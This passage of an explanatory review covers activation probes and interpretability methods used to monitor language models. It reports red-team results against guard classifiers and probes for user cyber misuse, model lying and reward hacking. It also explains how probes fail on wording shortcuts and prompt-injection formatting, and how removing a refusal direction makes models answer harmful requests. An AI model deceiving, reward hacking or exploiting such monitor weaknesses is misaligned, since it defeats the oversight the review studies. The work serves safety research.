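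To estimate how often the system misses attacks, Anthropic paid outside testers to attack it. They made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one *high-risk vulnerability*, which the team defined as a single attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per 100,000 attempts | Live traffic refused | Compute (previous generation = 100) |
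|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Single large guard reading whole exchanges | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small guard, then large guard | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and guard combined | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The reduction in computation is large and hard to dispute. The gain in robustness over the two middle systems is much less certain, because a second discovery would have doubled the last system's rate and put it above both. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the questions and the testers' rewards changed between tests. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% flag rate with 0.38% for an older Anthropic system, but two of the systems in their own comparison refused less. Adding the probe probably improved robustness somewhat, but it doesn't seem to have reduced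 refusals.

Google also uses probes. Kramár and colleagues say their results informed the cyberattack probes now running in user-facing versions of Gemini, but they don't report the flag rate in that deployment.

### Misuse that appears partway through a task

Many models now work as agents, running commands and reading the results over dozens of steps. Someone who wants to stop an agent from doing damage needs to know when the harm begins, so a single label for a whole session is not much help.

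Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) address this in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* with a probe for Beam, a language model from their company, Reflection AI. They had a language model split each session into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. This model then answered a fixed set of policy questions about each chunk and labelled it harmful or harmless, or left it unlabelled if the answers conflicted. They trained the probe on over a million labelled chunks. The probe scores every token and keeps a running summary of the session, so its score for a command can depend on what the user asked for much earlier.

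The test set contained 6,282 sessions, with 25,004 harmful chunks and 91,585 harmless ones. The team compared the probe with three language models acting as classifiers, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The team set every classifier's thresholds to flag at most 5%, or at most 1%, of harmless sessions in separate validation data.

| | Harmful chunks caught | Harmless chunks flagged | Harmful sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged |
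|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, 5% setting | 93.1% | 10.8% | 94.1% | 5.4% |
| Kimi K3, 5% setting | 72.7% | 7.2% | 92.6% | 5.9% |
| Probe, 1% setting | 65.0% | 1.6% | 80.2% | 1.0% |
| Kimi K3, 1% setting | 27.7% | 0.9% | 64.9% | 1.2% |

At the looser setting, the probe has almost no lead when we count whole sessions. Both classifiers flag more than nine in ten harmful sessions, but the probe is much better at locating the harm within a session. Its lead on chunks comes partly from flagging more chunks overall, including harmless ones, but it also ranks chunks better when we compare the two at the same false positive rate.

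Kimi K3 was at a disadvantage because the probe was trained on labels from the same process that produced the test labels, whereas Kimi K3 was given a written policy and one attempt at each chunk. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that a probe can beat such a classifier without being better than the slower process that produced the labels. Those labels also contain errors. The probe flagged 21% of the chunks labelled harmless in harmful sessions, and many of those appeared to be harmful when the team read them.

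If the goal is to interrupt an agent, the timing of the probe's first flag matters at least as much as the share of sessions it catches. Of 2,828 harmful sessions, the probe first flagged 279 before the first harmful chunk, 1,586 during it, and 795 (28%) only after it had ended. It never flagged the remaining 168. These figures are for the 5% setting, and a stricter threshold would presumably delay more of the flags.

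Some of the test sessions came from the team's own red-teaming and others from actual deployment. At the 1% setting, the probe caught 92% of the harmful red-teaming sessions and 73% of the harmful deployment sessions. A lack of training examples does not obviously explain the gap, because more than half the training sessions came from deployment. Real misuse may be harder to recognise than the misuse that researchers stage.

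The probe had mixed results on data from outside the project. At the 5% setting, it raised false alarms in 0.56% of 3,217 harmless programming sessions, while the three language models stayed below 0.1%. The language models judged whole sessions, which gave them fewer chances to go wrong. On standalone requests, the probe caught 78.7% of harmful ones with a false positive rate of 5.7%. Kimi K3 caught 75.5% with a rate of 2.9%, and all three language models did better than the probe when few false alarms were allowed. The probe's advantage seems limited to long sessions of the kind it trained on.

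Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had already succeeded against Beam. The probe cut the share of all attempts that succeeded unflagged from 8.27% to 0.56%. But for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours the attacker was trying to produce, at least one successful attack went unflagged. The attacker had never encountered the probe and so had no chance to work around it.

### Lies and cheating by the model itself

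Besides probes for harm caused by users, researchers have trained probes to detect misconduct by the model itself. Good test data for these is harder to find, because someone has to establish what the model "believed" or was trying to do.

Early results on detecting lies looked encouraging. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) reports that probes built by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) detected deceptive behaviour well, often better than methods that read only the model's text. McKenzie and colleagues cited those probes as evidence that probes can detect deception reliably across diverse datasets.

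Later tests have been much less favourable. Liars' Bench (2025) contains 72,863 lies and honest answers that four openly available models produced themselves. A statement counts as a lie if it contradicts the answer the model consistently gives when it has no reason to lie. Standard deception probes are trained on pairs in which the model makes the same statement, once when told to be honest and once when told to deceive. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that these probes performed close to chance on most of the benchmark's seven datasets when the threshold was set to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions.

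The probes did worst when a model denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although it had shown elsewhere that it knew. On these denials by Llama-3.3-70B, the benchmark's probe had an AUROC of 0.12, meaning it scored the honest answer above the lie in 88% of comparisons. A similar probe at the model's middle layer ranked the same lies well enough to seem fit for use on AUROC alone, but it flagged none of them at the 1% threshold.

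Activations can contain the information even when a probe scores far below 0.5. If a probe is wrong 88% of the time, reversing its verdicts would make it right 88% of the time, but only on that dataset. In an extreme case from *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), truth probes trained only where the model was complying honestly scored close to zero when the model was deceiving. Probes trained on a mixture of honest and deceptive contexts had an AUROC of 1.000 at the final layer. The experiments don't establish that earlier deception probes failed for this reason, but they show that a failed probe isn't enough to conclude that the model no longer represents the truth.

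One response is to train several probes. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that a single improved probe for all deception raised the AUROC by only 0.032, while matching a probe to each type of deception raised it by up to 0.108. The larger gain is an upper limit because it comes from choosing the best probe after seeing the results, but tests on synthetic data suggest that an engineer who knows the type of deception in advance could reach it. An organisation therefore has to guess beforehand which types of deception its model will produce.

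Another response avoids labelled lies. Researchers ask a model to play honest and deceptive characters, then use the differences between the resulting activations to choose which part of the activations the probe uses. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) found that probes limited in this way carried over to new datasets better than probes on the full activations. Al Zami and colleagues tried the idea on larger models and added characters who pretend not to know things. The resulting direction ranked lies above honest answers more reliably than probes trained on a single dataset for three of the four models, but it failed on the fourth, Qwen. None of the six detectors they compared caught half the lies on any model when the threshold was set to flag 1% of the honest answers in each dataset.

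Probes for cheating have been better received, though the published evidence for them is thinner. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on a task without doing what its designers intended, for example by exploiting a bug in the grading program. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports this behaviour in 50% to 96% of attempts by three leading open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common tests for agents. These rates depend on what counts as hacking. Goodfire's examples include copying a remembered solution and reasoning about hidden tests, which are much milder than breaking into the grading software.

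Goodfire's researchers built probes to detect cheating in agents' work. They derived the signal for cheating by subtracting the average activation on one set of simple, artificial programming examples from the average on a contrasting set. They report that the probes generalise well beyond the training data and catch cheating that a language model misses when it reads the agent's written reasoning. The second result matters if it holds up, because an agent's written reasoning may not mention the cheating. However, deception probes also looked good in their first tests, and later tests on a large collection of lies from several models and settings showed how narrowly they worked.

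### What a high score leaves unexplained

When a probe performs well on new data, the activations must contain something that separates harmful cases from harmless ones, but the detection rate doesn't identify what it is. In the test on Llama's denials of knowledge, 125 of the 139 lies say that the model doesn't know the answer. A rule that checks only whether the reply denies knowledge has an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations. Any probe with a similar score could be responding to the model's hidden knowledge or merely to the wording of the reply.

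Al Zami and colleagues separated these possibilities by keeping only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." The reply was a lie in 78 cases and true in 112. With the wording fixed, their main role-play directions at Llama's middle layer did no better than random directions could. Much of the directions' earlier success on these lies had come from detecting the wording. A different direction, based on the contrast between questions a model can answer and questions nobody can, separated the lies from the true replies on two models, narrowly did so on a third, and failed on the fourth.

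Goodfire searched internet text for the passages that produce its signal most strongly, to identify what the signal represents. One passage was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests, and another described a program that hid information in images in order to cheat. Since the signal came from artificial programming examples, these passages make it less likely that the signal is only a quirk of code. But they show only what tends to accompany the signal. The probe might fire in an agent's session because the agent is discussing tests, even if it isn't cheating on them.

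An engineer could instead build the detector from parts of the network whose meaning seems clear. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected individual neurons (single units inside an MLP block) by reading the passages that activate them and checking what they add to the model's output. Selecting them required no labelled examples, and they generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search. They usually did worse than classifiers trained on labels, so an engineer who chooses them for their clearer meaning can expect to miss more harm.

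## Testing whether the signal a probe reads is the cause of the decision

When a probe fires on a request that the watched model also refuses, we can explain almost exactly why the probe fired, because its score is a weighted sum. Establishing whether the signal it picked up caused the model to refuse is much harder, and researchers have to change the activation the probe reads to find out.

### Splitting the score among components

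The example probe from earlier, with weights (2, −1) and a bias of −1, fired on the activation (1.5, 0.5). Because the residual stream is a sum, we can divide that activation among the components that contributed to it. Suppose there are three: the token's embedding (the list of numbers the token starts with), one attention head and one MLP block.

| Component | Output | Contribution to the raw score |
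|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.3 |
| Attention head | (1.0, 0.0) | 2.0 |
| MLP block | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.2 |
| Bias | | −1.0 |
| Total | (1.5, 0.5) | 1.5 |

The head contributes most of the score. Without its output, the raw score falls to −0.5, which the sigmoid turns into about 0.38, and the probe doesn't flag the input. The same arithmetic works for a real model with thousands of components, apart from rounding errors, as long as the probe reads the residual stream directly.

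A large contribution doesn't always explain why the probe flagged this text and not another. If the head also writes (0.9, 0.0) on harmless requests, it adds 1.8 to their scores, so only 0.2 of the 2.0 it adds to the flagged request's score is specific to that request. Comparing a head's contribution with its contribution on a similar harmless request is therefore more informative than comparing it with zero.

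Rescaling can make the sum inexact, depending on where it happens. Many probes standardise each number in the activation by subtracting its average over the training texts and dividing by its standard deviation. These constants are the same for every text, so an engineer can fold them into the probe's weights, as Tsatsos (2026) does in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, and the split stays exact.

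The model's own normalisation is different because it divides by a quantity that depends on the activation. One common version divides by the root mean square of the activation's numbers, which is about 1.12 for (1.5, 0.5). A probe reading the result with the same weights would give a raw score of 1.24, of which the head supplies 1.79. Subtracting the head's share gives a predicted score of −0.55 without the head. But if we remove the head and normalise again, the remaining (0.5, 0.5) becomes (1, 1), and the score is 0. The shares still add up to the original score, but we can no longer use them to predict the effect of removing a component.

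Even without normalisation, that prediction can fail because the outputs of later components depend on those of earlier ones. For example, without the head's output, the MLP block might write (0.9, 0.4) instead of (0.3, 0.4). The score would then be 0.7, and the probe would still fire. To test the prediction, a researcher has to run the model again with the head removed. The layers above the one the probe reads contribute nothing to the probe's score, but they may well determine whether the model refuses.

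### Whether the probe reads harm or wording

Knowing that a head contributed 2.0 doesn't tell us what the probe's direction represents. A flexible enough probe might even have memorised its training data without finding any real pattern. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in 2019, the *control task*, in which the researcher gives the inputs random labels and trains the same kind of probe to predict them. Barez and colleagues give the resulting measure:

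selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

A probe that reaches 95% accuracy on harm labels and 55% on random labels has a selectivity of 40 points. If it reached 90% on random labels, it could fit almost any labels, so its accuracy on harm would be weak evidence about what the activations encode.

High selectivity doesn't rule out a shortcut, though. A probe that responds only to the word "poison" could do well on the real labels and badly on random ones. To detect such shortcuts, researchers need harmless texts that contain words like "poison" and harmful texts that don't.

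Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) built such texts for *False Sense of Security*. They trained classifiers on the last token's activation at the last layer to separate public collections of harmful prompts from ordinary instructions. A word-counting classifier without access to the model scored 84% to 100% on the same kind of task, usually above 95%, so vocabulary alone was almost enough to separate the two groups.

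They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each harmful prompt while keeping its grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". GPT-4o also rephrased these harmless versions. The last test used the harmless prompts in XSTest, a public test set. These prompts contain alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program).

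| Test texts | Share classified correctly |
|---|---|
| New texts from the training collections | Over 98% |
| Harmful prompts made harmless, same phrasing | 8–37% |
| The same harmless prompts, rephrased | 83–100% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts with alarming words | 20–60% |

So the probes flagged most of the prompts that were only phrased like harmful ones. Probes on the first or middle layer still performed poorly on new collections, and a small neural network misjudged the cleaned prompts as badly as the linear classifier did. Yet when Wang and colleagues asked the models directly whether prompts were harmful, at least 96.5% of the answers were correct on each of four collections. The models evidently distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones in a way these probes did not detect.

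Wang and colleagues conclude that this failure is inherent to probing. Their experiments support a narrower conclusion, because the harmful and harmless training prompts came from different collections with different phrasing, which made phrasing easy to learn. The result for rephrased prompts also calls for caution, because a probe that called every rephrased text harmless, including the harmful ones, would score 100% on that test.

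A later experiment changed only the training data. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes that detect instructions an outsider has planted in the emails or files an AI agent reads. In the usual test for such probes, seven numbers for position in the conversation and text length were enough to reach an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, without any information from the model.

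Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with a "clean twin", the same moment in the same task without the planted instruction, and with a "look-alike", a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. In applications seen during training, the standard probes flagged a median of 80% of clean twins and 98% of look-alikes. Adding both kinds of text to the training data as harmless examples, and attacks without the special formatting as harmful ones, lowered these rates to 17% and 11%. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the improved probe still caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 91% for the same classifier trained on the standard data.

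The activations must therefore have already contained a better signal, and the training examples determined whether the probe used it. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that probes inherently rely on shallow cues. But the repair was only partial. In applications absent from training, false alarms stayed low, but the repaired probe flagged 58% of attacks written as plain text at the default threshold, compared with 95% for the standard probe.

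Tsatsos also tested how much probes for harmful requests learn beyond vocabulary. He trained them on XSTest, where the harmful and harmless prompts use the same alarming words. On types of prompt left out of training, probes on four models had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. When he trained on all of XSTest and tested on another benchmark, OR-Bench, the probes' advantage was 0.03 to 0.20, which was smaller than on XSTest for three of the four models. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are labeled harmless, and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Some of the flagged prompts may really be harmful, since the labels come from the benchmark's own moderation, but the probes seem to respond partly to harm and partly to a prompt sounding harmful.

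In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added an instruction after the user's message telling the model to classify the message, and applied the probe at the end of that instruction. This raised AUROC by up to about 4 points on datasets left out of training. On two of the three models, the meaningless labels A and B worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign", so the gain there doesn't depend on words about harm in the instruction. David and Fomin don't claim that the probe reads actual harmfulness.

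*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) reports that probes trained on texts inserted into a fixed template did nearly as well as probes trained on exact model messages, and takes this as evidence that the probes had learned to detect harmfulness rather than formatting. The result makes it less likely that the probes rely on message format, but it doesn't show whether they rely on trigger words or phrasing, because those go into the template unchanged.

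### Changing the signal and observing the model

A detector can be useful even if the model never uses the information it detects. Barez and colleagues describe probes that detected, with an AUROC above 99%, when a model with a hidden, triggered behaviour was about to misbehave, although the probes' training data contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour. Causation matters when someone claims that the model refused *because* it recognised the harm. To test that claim, researchers remove, replace or add the signal.

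In *amnesic probing*, a researcher removes the part of an activation that lies along the probe's direction and lets the model continue from there. For an activation h and probe weights w, the new activation is

h̃ = h − ((h · w) / ‖w‖²) w

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. In the example, h · w is 2.5 and ‖w‖² is 5, so we subtract half of (2, −1) from (1.5, 0.5) and get (0.5, 1). The weighted sum is now zero, leaving only the bias of −1. Every text would get this score after the removal, so the probe can no longer tell harmful from harmless.

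If the model refuses fewer harmful requests after researchers remove the probe's direction, something along that direction was necessary for at least some refusals. If nothing changes, the conclusion is weaker, because another direction may carry the same information. Researchers can train a new probe on what remains, remove its direction too, and repeat. But Barez and colleagues warn that erasing information may leave some of it behind or damage other concepts.

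*Ablation* is the broader term for removing a direction, or a component's whole output, from the computation. *Patching* replaces it with its value from another input. For example, a researcher could save the part of the activation along the probe's direction when the model reads "How do I poison my neighbour's dog?" and insert it while the model reads "How do I feed my neighbour's dog?" If the model now refuses, the inserted part was *sufficient* to produce a refusal in that context. Inserting the value from the harmless request while the model reads the harmful one tests whether the original part was *necessary* for the refusal.

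*Steering* also tests sufficiency. The researcher adds a multiple of a direction r to the activation h, giving h + αr, and increases α until the behaviour changes or the text becomes incoherent. A large α can produce an activation unlike any the model normally computes, and the model may then behave strangely for reasons unrelated to the property. Patching reduces this risk by using values from real inputs, although no real text may produce the patched combination.

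A useful check is to steer the model both ways along the direction a probe reads. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes doing this with a direction that tracks whether a model's answer is correct. The effects depended mainly on the size of the push and were similar whether it went towards correctness or away from it, which suggests that steering disturbed the model generally rather than controlling correctness. The paper also reports that a refusal probe refitted on activations before normalisation was as accurate as the original but had half the causal effect. Choosing the most accurate probe is therefore not a reliable way to find the direction that most affects behaviour.

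### A case where the signal is everywhere but matters only in places

Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, ran several of these tests on models that answer spoken requests. Their *refusal margin* measures how strongly a model leans toward refusing at the first word of its answer, by comparing the raw scores of typical refusal openings, such as "Sorry", with those of openings such as "Sure". At each layer, they took the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests as the direction to remove.

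In Qwen2.5-Omni, this direction separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly at every layer of the language model that Foo and Lee tested, with an AUROC of at least 0.997. Removing it at layer 16 lowered the refusal margin by 7.10, but removing it at layer 8 lowered the margin by only 0.10. Random directions changed the margin by at most 0.02. When Foo and Lee removed the layer-16 direction and then restored each request's original value along it, they recovered 95% of the lost margin. So a probe at layer 8 would have separated the requests almost perfectly, even though the model's refusal barely depended on that layer's direction alone.

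Layer 8 may still matter despite this result, because later layers may restore a signal removed at one layer, which researchers call *self-repair*. Removing the directions at layers 8 to 15 together lowered the margin by 6.01, which is consistent with self-repair. But layer 15 has a large effect by itself, so this experiment doesn't show how much the earlier layers contributed.

In another test, Foo and Lee removed a direction inside the speech encoder, the part that turns sound into activations, and the margin did not change. They treat this result as uninformative because only 2% to 3% of what they removed would have remained after the encoder's final normalisation and pooling.

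Wording is a confound here too, because the harmful requests used natural phrasing while most of the harmless ones came from templates. When Foo and Lee refitted the layer-16 direction using naturally phrased harmless prompts, its effect on the margin shrank from 7.10 to 1.79. An intervention can show that a model depends on a direction without showing how much of the direction represents harm, because the researcher's choice of examples defines the direction.

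A large change in the margin may also leave the answer the same. The table covers the four models that Foo and Lee tested on kinds of harm they left out when fitting the direction.

| Model | Refusal margin before removal | Change after removal | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
| Voxtral | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49% |
| Ultravox | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |
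| DeSTA2.5 | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |

Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 started with higher margins and may still have leaned towards refusal after the removal. Showing that this is the full explanation would take further evidence, because the starting margins and the changes come from separate runs. But a researcher who measured only the margin would have judged the four interventions about equally successful.

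### Harm and refusal as separate directions

Much of this work goes back to Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), who argued in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal in 13 chat models. They computed candidate directions from the average activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and kept the one that best controlled refusal on separate examples. Removing this direction at every layer made the models answer many harmful requests they would normally refuse. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

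The claim that a single direction controls refusal now looks too strong. According to *Minionese* (2026), a 2025 study by Wollschläger and colleagues found whole families of directions that can control refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. In one model, the cosine similarity between the directions for these kinds was mostly 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet steering along any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way, and the refusals differed mainly in style.

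Steering is a weaker test of a probe if many different directions can make a model refuse, because success with the probe's direction then doesn't show that the model normally uses it. Joad and colleagues found a more specific effect when they removed a direction instead. Without the safety direction, safety refusals largely disappeared, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that called for other kinds of refusal.

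The refusal direction does not seem to represent harm either. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the instruction differ from those at the end of the prompt, and they used this difference to get separate directions for harm and refusal. In Llama 2, they report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two. Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so they needed a test in which the two should have opposite effects. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no.

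For a request to make a cake, the model answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally does not. Zhao and colleagues conclude that only the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement of the request.

The change to "Certainly" is good evidence, since a direction that only triggered refusals would be unlikely to produce an agreeable word. The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence. A reader on the forum LessWrong pointed out that "No" answers the question rather than refusing to answer it. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction may work at a shallow level, by bringing out words associated with refusing. Their own example of a bomb request fits this explanation, because adding the refusal direction changed the correct "Certainly" to "No". The direction probably favours the word "No" whatever the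 question, since an unchanged judgement can't explain why the answer changed.

Angles between directions are weaker evidence than these experiments. Tsatsos found that further training rotated the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts by 17° to 35°, but a probe trained on the original model worked almost as well on the further-trained models, and sometimes slightly better. Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, reported that a probe reading the start of a model's answer was almost perpendicular to the refusal direction in six of seven models. However, Mitra withdrew support for the paper's empirical results in November 2026 after finding errors in the evaluation code.

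If harm and refusal are separate, the model may still use the harm signal to decide whether to refuse. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that removing a learned harm direction at one layer cut refusals from about 94% to about 60% in two models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B. The direction evidently contributed to many refusals. Most refusals remained, however, and the experiment doesn't show whether other layers supplied the same information or the models had other reasons to refuse.

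In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) asked what refusal depends on. He located a set of directions in OLMo-3 that carry moral content, such as the difference between a moral story and a neutral one. Using 42 pairs of matched requests, he then patched larger and larger parts of this set from one request into the other. As he patched more, the effect on the model's moral judgement grew to about two-thirds of the full effect, but the effect on refusal levelled off at what a single harm direction could achieve. About three-quarters of the causal input to refusal lay outside the moral directions.

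In OLMo-3, a probe for harm may read something close to part of what causes refusal, while a probe for moral wrongness in general would mostly read information that doesn't affect refusal. This result may not carry over to other models. In Llama, refusal depended on broader moral content, and the Qwen sample was too small to tell. In GPT-OSS, which reasons in writing before it answers, refusal depended on harm, but the written reasoning could still reverse the decision in either direction.

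## Tracing a decision to features and circuits

Removing or adding a direction can show that a harm signal affects a refusal, but not how the model computed that signal from the words of the request. To find out, researchers split the computation into smaller parts and trace how each part affects the next. For years, most of the field thought that single neurons, the obvious parts to use, mixed too many unrelated signals to explain much.

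### Why one neuron can respond to several things

A well-known neuron in an early image-recognition network responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron that responds to unrelated things *polysemantic*. The standard explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons by using overlapping patterns of neuron activity. The overlap causes little interference as long as few of the properties are present at once.

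For example, two neurons can represent three properties if the directions are spread evenly around a circle. Suppose the direction for poison is (1, 0), for cookery (−0.5, 0.87) and for football (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron responds to all three, but we can still recover the properties of a text that involves only poison, at strength 2. Its activation is (2, 0), and the dot product of that with each direction is 2 for poison and −1 for each of the others. Setting the negative results to zero leaves only poison, at strength 2.

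A text about both poison and cookery, each at strength 1, has the activation (0.5, 0.87). The same procedure returns 0.5 for each, half the true value, because the two directions partly cancel.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

In a real network nobody knows the directions beforehand. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that learns them from a large collection of activations, without labels. For an activation x it computes

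f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The list f has one number for each *feature*, the usual name for a property that a network represents, and it is normally much longer than x. Each column of D is one feature's direction, and x̂ is the SAE's attempt to rebuild x from the active features. Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term penalises lost information, and the second penalises having many features active at once. The constant λ sets the balance between them. Engineers usually fix the length of D's columns, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking f and lengthening the columns, without making fewer features active.

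We can build an SAE for the example by using the three directions in both W and D and setting b and c to zero. With λ = 0.1, the text about poison alone has a loss of 0.2, all of it from the second term. The text about poison and cookery has a loss of 0.35, of which 0.25 comes from the imperfect reconstruction.

An SAE describes the activations at one point in the network, but not how an MLP block turns the features below it into the features above it. A *transcoder* has the same form and sparsity penalty, but it learns to reproduce the block's output from its input, so researchers can put it in the block's place. In a *cross-layer transcoder*, a feature that reads from one layer can write to several later ones.

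Barez and colleagues describe a way to check how much such a replacement preserves:

loss recovery = (loss with replacement − loss with component removed) / (original loss − loss with component removed)

If a model's loss is 2.0 normally, 5.0 without the component and 2.3 with the replacement, the replacement recovers 90% of the difference. That would be a good result for a language model overall. But this figure is an average over ordinary text, so the missing 10% could include much of a rare computation, such as one that recognises nerve agents.

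### From the verdict back to the input

To trace why the guard model flags "How do I poison my neighbour's dog?", we first choose a number to explain, such as the raw score for the word "unsafe" minus the score for "safe" when the guard gives its verdict. For a model that refuses requests itself, this number could be the refusal margin used by Foo and Lee.

The researcher replaces the MLP blocks with transcoders, runs the guard, and computes how much each active feature contributes to the chosen number. The next step is to ask the same question about the most important of these features, and so on back to the words of the request. The result is an *attribution graph*, whose nodes are features and whose links are contributions. In the simplest case, the link from feature s to feature t has the weight

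A = zₛ × (rₜ · wₛ)

where zₛ is how active the source is, wₛ is the direction it writes and rₜ is the direction the target reads. The version given by Barez and colleagues adds up what the source writes at every layer and carries each contribution through the attention heads in between. To keep the contributions additive, the method holds the attention patterns and the normalisation constants at the values they had on this one input.

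An invented graph for the dog question might contain these links:

| From | To | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| "Poisoning" (activity 2.0) | "Request to harm an animal" | 2.0 × 0.6 = 1.2 |
| "Someone else's pet" (1.5) | "Request to harm an animal" | 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 |
| "How-to question" (1.0) | "Request to harm an animal" | 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.2 |
| Bias | "Request to harm an animal" | −0.5 |
| "Request to harm an animal" (1.5) | "Unsafe" score | 1.5 × 2.0 = 3.0 |
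| "Poisoning" (2.0) | "Unsafe" score | 2.0 × 0.25 = 0.5 |
| Transcoder error | "Unsafe" score | −0.3 |

Most of the score of 3.2 comes from a feature that combines three facts about the question, and only 0.5 comes directly from the mention of poison. The last row is the part of the MLP blocks' output that the transcoders did not reproduce, and no one knows what it represents.

This is still a hypothesis about the guard, derived from a copy of it. To test it, the researcher sets "poisoning" to zero in the original guard. According to the graph, "request to harm an animal" should fall from 1.5 to 0.3 and the score from 3.2 to 0.3. If the score falls only to 2.4, the graph is incomplete. Perhaps the attention heads attend to different tokens once the feature is gone, a change the graph leaves out because it holds attention patterns fixed.

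*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, traces a refusal by Claude 3.5 Haiku. The team asked the model for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which give off toxic gas when mixed, and it apologised and declined. Working back from the start of the apology, they found features that are active when the assistant refuses. These received input from features for harmful requests in general, which in turn received input from features for the danger of combining the two chemicals. The team then suppressed groups of features on this path to check their influence on later groups and on the reply.

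This case is useful because neither "bleach" nor "ammonia" is alarming in a request about cleaning, so the refusal seems to have depended on what the model had learned about mixing them. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues also concluded that later training had combined many specific dangers, learned from ordinary text, into a general signal for harmful requests.

It still explains only one reply to one prompt. The team said its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and the published cases presumably come from that quarter. A raw graph can also have too many nodes to read, so researchers prune it and group similar features, and readers see the result of those choices.

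Researchers can also search for a circuit among whole attention heads and MLP blocks. One method, ACDC, tests connections by removing them one at a time and keeps those the behaviour depends on. A faster method, edge attribution patching, uses gradients to estimate the effects of many individual removals at once, but it can misjudge components that act together. Neither method needs a transcoder, but the resulting circuit may contain a head whose function nobody can describe.

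### What makes a circuit a good explanation

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit in 2022, when they studied how the language model GPT-2 picks the right name to complete a sentence. Let F(M) be the full model's score on some behaviour, and let F(C) be the score when only the circuit C works normally and the rest of the model stays fixed at reference values.

*Faithfulness* requires F(C) to be close to F(M), so that the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour. *Completeness* requires the two scores to stay close when any group K of the circuit's components is removed from both the circuit and the full model. *Minimality* requires that removing any single component noticeably changes the circuit's score, at least when some other components are also missing.

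Suppose attention head A normally produces a guard's "unsafe" score of 3, and head B produces the same score if A is removed. A circuit containing only A also scores 3, so it is perfectly faithful. But if we remove A from both, the circuit's score drops to 0 while the full guard still scores 3, so the circuit is incomplete. Adding B makes it complete. Adding a third head that only tracks punctuation would make it no longer minimal.

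An engineer who had checked only faithfulness would wrongly expect the guard to stop firing when A fails. The formulas that Barez and colleagues give for causal tests catch the same mistake:

necessity = 1 − (score with the circuit removed / score of the full model)

sufficiency = score with only the circuit active / score of the full model

The circuit with A alone has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0, and the circuit with both heads scores 1 on both measures. Barez and colleagues write, however, that a circuit is seldom small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that it typically explains 60% to 80% of the variance in a behaviour. For a safety verdict, the unexplained part may include the unusual inputs that matter most.

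Because different methods report different measures, the same survey proposes five dimensions on which to judge any mechanistic explanation:

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
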